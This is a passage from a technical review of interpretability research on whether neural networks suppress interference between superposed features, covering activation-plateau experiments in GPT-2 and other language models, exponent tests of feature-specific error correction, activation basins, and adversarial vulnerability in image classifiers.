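Borobia and colleagues also give up a claim that might have supported the idea of a threshold reset. They first claimed that the thresholded outputs of networks trained on the fourth power of the error still identified active features after linear readouts had failed. When they gave fitted linear readouts the same neuron outputs and a tuned cutoff, the two methods tied in 103 of 120 networks, though both failed completely in 60 of those ties. In ten more networks, which were wider, the network's own output could handle an average of two more active features than the linear readouts.

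But a network's output layer is a linear readout of its neurons, so an equally good linear readout always existed, and the fitting procedure failed to find it. Borobia and colleagues therefore don't treat the lead as evidence of a nonlinear advantage.

Before a latent count could support a conclusion about resets, researchers would have to show by intervention that the network uses the counted features. The count would also have to stay about the same across dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and seeds. Researchers would then need to identify which features each layer computes from others in superposition, and measure how many features are active at once and how much their values vary.

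Finally, they would need an upper limit on what a network of that width and depth can compute without a reset, including the constants. Neither existing scale provides such a limit. The d^(3/2) scale comes from a construction that already includes a reset, and Adler and Shavit's upper limit applies to networks with or without a reset.

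## Experiments that look for a reset in the network itself

Researchers can also look for a reset without counting features, by changing a network's activations partway through its computation and measuring how much of the change reaches the output. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, these experiments test whether the network's overall response is what a reset should produce, rather than whether each feature returns to its proper value.

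### What a reset should do to a small push

Suppose a network resets its features with a cutoff of ½ and, for simplicity, that the features have perpendicular directions of length one. A push of length 0.3 along an inactive feature's direction raises that feature's readout to 0.3, and the reset returns it to zero. A push of length 0.6 turns the feature on. A push along an even mixture of 100 feature directions changes each readout by only a tenth of the push's length, so it has no effect until its length exceeds 5.

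Interference resembles an even mixture of many features, because it adds a small amount to many readouts. If a network suppresses interference, small changes to a normal activation should barely affect its output, and a change along one feature should start to affect the output at a smaller size than a change spread over many features.

### Flat regions in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested both predictions on GPT‑2 small. They ran ten-token texts through the model, changed the residual stream at the last token just before the second layer, and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the change. In some runs they added a multiple of a direction to the activation. In others they rotated the activation towards the direction, keeping its length constant, and used the angle to measure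 the size of the change.

Rotating real activations in random directions barely changed the network's output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. The researchers called this flat region an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution did not have one.

The researchers needed feature directions to test the second prediction. As a substitute, they used the difference between the original activation and another real one, which they expected to involve a couple of hundred features. Pushing the original activation towards other real activations changed the output sooner than pushing it towards random points.

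This second result has not held up well. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, noticed that every such push also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. They instead pushed along the difference between two other activations, either both real or both random. At layer 6, averaged over about 2 million tokens, the real and random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the comparison.

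Lee and Heimersheim also tested the directions of sparse autoencoder latents. All of them affected the output more than uniformly random directions did. Uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. When the random directions had a realistic spread, the result depended on the type of autoencoder and its sparsity level, and latents from sparser dictionaries had more effect. Latents from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output were no more influential than latents from ordinary autoencoders.

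### Other explanations for a flat response

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of Hänni and colleagues' theoretical paper, objected in the comments that Heimersheim and Mendel's results provide little evidence about the theory. Chan argued that a model that behaves correctly on normal text and represents features as directions would produce the same results even without superposition.

Heimersheim agreed that the results can't distinguish a model with superposition from one without it. But correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model is insensitive to small changes, so Heimersheim still thought some kind of error correction was needed, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

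Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, later located the effect more precisely. They gave GPT‑2 Large pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation from one prompt's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. Each layer made these plateaus flatter and the switch sharper. Holding the output of the neuron layers constant removed the plateaus, while holding attention constant had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, had nearly the same plateaus.

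Small changes therefore seem to shrink gradually over many layers, not in a single correction step. The effect isn't universal, since the output changed at a steady rate for other pairs of prompts.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the model cleans up each latent separately. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing each active latent with another that fires about equally often. These activations were even more sensitive to small pushes than random points. Choosing latents with realistic similarities to one another made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but their plateaus were still less pronounced.

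A reset that works on each feature separately should work for any small set of active features, so sums of latents should have plateaus if the latents are features. If they don't, either the latents don't match the features closely enough, or the model's robustness depends on which features occur together.

### A test for individual directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the second prediction with a more careful test. Instead of comparing feature directions with random ones, they asked whether a model is more sensitive to two candidate directions than to mixtures of the two. They model the response to a push v as

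response = G(Σ sᵢ |uᵢ · v|^p), summed over the candidate directions

Here uᵢ is a candidate direction of length one, sᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it, and G is a function that turns the total into a response. The exponent p determines how much the response depends on whether a push is concentrated or spread out.

Suppose there are two perpendicular directions with a sensitivity of 1, and a push of length 1 along either is just enough to leave the plateau. An equal mixture of the same length has a component of 1/√2, or about 0.71, along each direction. With p = 2, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the mixture works just as well. With p = 4, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the mixture falls short. In general, the mixture has to have a length of 2^(1/2 − 1/p):

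| Exponent p | Total for a mixture of length 1 | Length at which the mixture leaves the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.42 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.41 |

In the last row, each direction has an independent cutoff, as in the idealised reset. An exponent above 2 means that the model dampens a push spread over several features, which is necessary for suppressing interference.

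With an exponent of exactly 2, the response can't favour features in this way. If all the sensitivities are equal, the response depends only on the length of the push. If they differ, a push along a mixture of two sensitive features still has more effect than one along a less sensitive feature. The response also has at most d independent sensitivities, where d is the number of dimensions in the layer, so it can't single out more than d features.

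### The measured exponents

In the main experiments, the researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they took the median response over 30 short texts and found the smallest angle at which it exceeded half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce alone. They repeated this for a range of mixtures of the two directions and fitted p to the resulting angles.

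The candidate features came from three sources. The first was contrastive directions, which are differences in average activation between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts (such as wealth and tense), ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and the experiment used the 318 pairs whose directions barely overlapped. The second was MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that searches for directions that cause the largest change in a later layer. The third was the 33 most active of the 16,384 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary.

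The baselines were uniformly random directions, average differences between randomly paired texts, and principal components (PCA), the directions along which activations vary most.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
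| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

A mixture of two random directions is another random direction, so we would expect its exponent to be near 2. Directions from random texts are a stricter baseline, because they come from real activations in the same way as the contrastive directions and differ only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive directions and the latents are clearly above this baseline. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval overlaps with the baseline's.

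The contrastive result also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It still held when the researchers changed the layers, threshold, source of text and measure of response, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated 40 of the contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

### A toy network with known features

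Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to a small network that removes noise from its input, to check that the exponent responds to real features. The network has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, with two active at a time. Its neurons apply the function tanh³, which shrinks small values almost to zero and caps large ones.

For the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest with 16 features per neuron. The exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true features, and was already between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of 0.8. In the network with 8,192 features, pushes along two single features passed the threshold at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3, an equal mixture of the two at 4.7, and random directions at 5.9.

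The values measured in language models could therefore come either from imperfect estimates of features that have higher exponents or from accurate estimates in a model that suppresses noise only weakly. Results from the toy network don't settle which explanation is right, because the network has random connections, two adjustable numbers and an activation function suited to removing noise. They show that noise suppression can produce exponents above 2, but not that training leads to such a mechanism.

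### Suppression without exact restoration

An exponent of 2.42 is much closer to 2 than to an independent cutoff for each feature. The researchers tested the formula only on pairs of features. If it also held for an equal mixture of 100 features, the mixture would have to be 100^(1/2 − 1/2.42), or about 1.5, times as long as a push along one feature, compared with ten times as long if the cutoffs were independent. Even the toy network's highest exponent, 3.4, gives a factor of only 2.6.

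The exponent also describes when the model's response becomes large, not what happens to a feature's value. A network that shrank small errors slightly at each layer would still have plateaus, even if it never returned a feature to exactly on or off. To test for exact restoration, researchers would have to disturb one feature's value and check whether later layers return it to its original value.

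Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe two further explanations for plateaus. The model may have learned a general robustness unrelated to superposition. Alternatively, normal activations may lie on a curved surface, and the layers may return nearby points to it without treating feature directions specially. They argue that the gap between candidate features and controls still shows that the model treats the candidates differently, whatever causes the plateaus.

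*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), from Goodfire, supports a picture based on regions of activation space. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues measured how much a few layers stretch or compress the space around an activation in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Real activations sat in separate basins, where the layers compress nearby points relative to their surroundings, with strongly stretched regions between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin. As they passed through more layers, their length grew at a rate closer to that of real activations, which suggests that the layers move them towards more natural regions.

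Some basins correspond to recognisable features. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three different basins. The researchers used this to switch the model from English to Chinese, adjusting the size of each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On general web text, the model's top prediction was then Chinese 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best push of a fixed size.

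The improvement is good evidence that the basins matter for behaviour. But a basin attracts the whole activation, whereas a theoretical reset corrects many features separately and in any sparse combination. Finlayson and colleagues call their work largely exploratory and expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts.

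### Why these tests give no count

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel hoped that sensitivity might help to estimate the total number of features. One way would be to search for every direction with a high exponent and count them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried such a search and report a preliminary finding that it returns high-exponent directions that don't otherwise behave like features. A high exponent therefore seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Their test of latents covered only 33 of the 16,384 in the dictionary (0.2 per cent), all chosen because they were unusually active.

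*In search of natural features* (2026), a LessWrong post, scores each direction by how much more a layer of neurons amplifies an activation's component along it when that component is large than when it is small. A high score means that the layer strengthens signals and suppresses noise in that direction. Latents scored higher than typical activations, but other directions scored higher still. A search for high-scoring directions, started from more than 100,000 tokens in a version of GPT‑2 small, always ended at one of the same four directions. These roughly corresponded to the word "the", blank space, the middle of words, and abstract nouns.

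The four directions, like a dictionary size, are not a count of features. An earlier version of the score gave about 100 directions, and the post's author doubts that most of the four are features in the usual sense. They may partly reflect the directions along which activations vary most.

The author also tried the push test on pairs of these directions in GPT‑2 XL and found that the flat region was not convex, because its boundary bends inwards in places. This suggests that the model treats the directions unusually, but it doesn't replicate the earlier result, because an exponent above 2 implies a boundary that bulges outwards.

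### Adversarial examples and accumulated interference

None of the pushes in these experiments were designed to defeat a reset. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network fail. An attacker can choose changes whose interference adds up instead of partly cancelling, so adversarial examples can reveal how much interference a network fails to remove.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed that training similar models to resist attacks reduced the number of features they represented per dimension. The arrangement of features also mattered, since vulnerability dipped when features formed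 opposite pairs.

Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage from an adversarial attack builds up from layer to layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on successive stages of ResNet18, an image classifier, and counted the active latents for 100,000 normal and 100,000 attacked images. Of the two attacks they used, one changes the image in a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the other refines the change over many steps.

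| Stage of ResNet18 | Active latents, normal images | Ratio, one-step attack | Ratio, many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 1.02 | 2.8 |

The extra activity from the stronger attack grows sharply at the last stage, which a complete reset at every stage should prevent. The extra activity from the weaker attack almost disappears, as it would if the network suppressed less precisely aimed errors. Both patterns fit a partial reset, but neither is strong evidence for one. Each stage has its own dictionary, the latents may respond unreliably to unusual images, and an attack aimed at the final output could have its largest effect at the last stage for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't control superposition in a real network, so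 they can't measure how much it contributes to the network's vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a case simple enough that the best attack can be calculated exactly. Their main network passes its input through a narrow linear layer, and a readout layer then computes a score for each class. The best attack for turning one class into another changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' readout weights. Attacks found by ordinary optimisation matched this prediction with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of attacks that worked on both of two separately trained networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar.

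This network has no nonlinear step between its input and its scores, so it has no reset, and the attacks exploit the full interference. Stevinson and colleagues also found attacks with the predicted structure in larger image classifiers, where they placed the narrow layer just before the final readout. Interference there would remain even if every earlier layer restored its features perfectly, so a successful attack on a deep network doesn't by itself show that errors build up from layer to layer. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.
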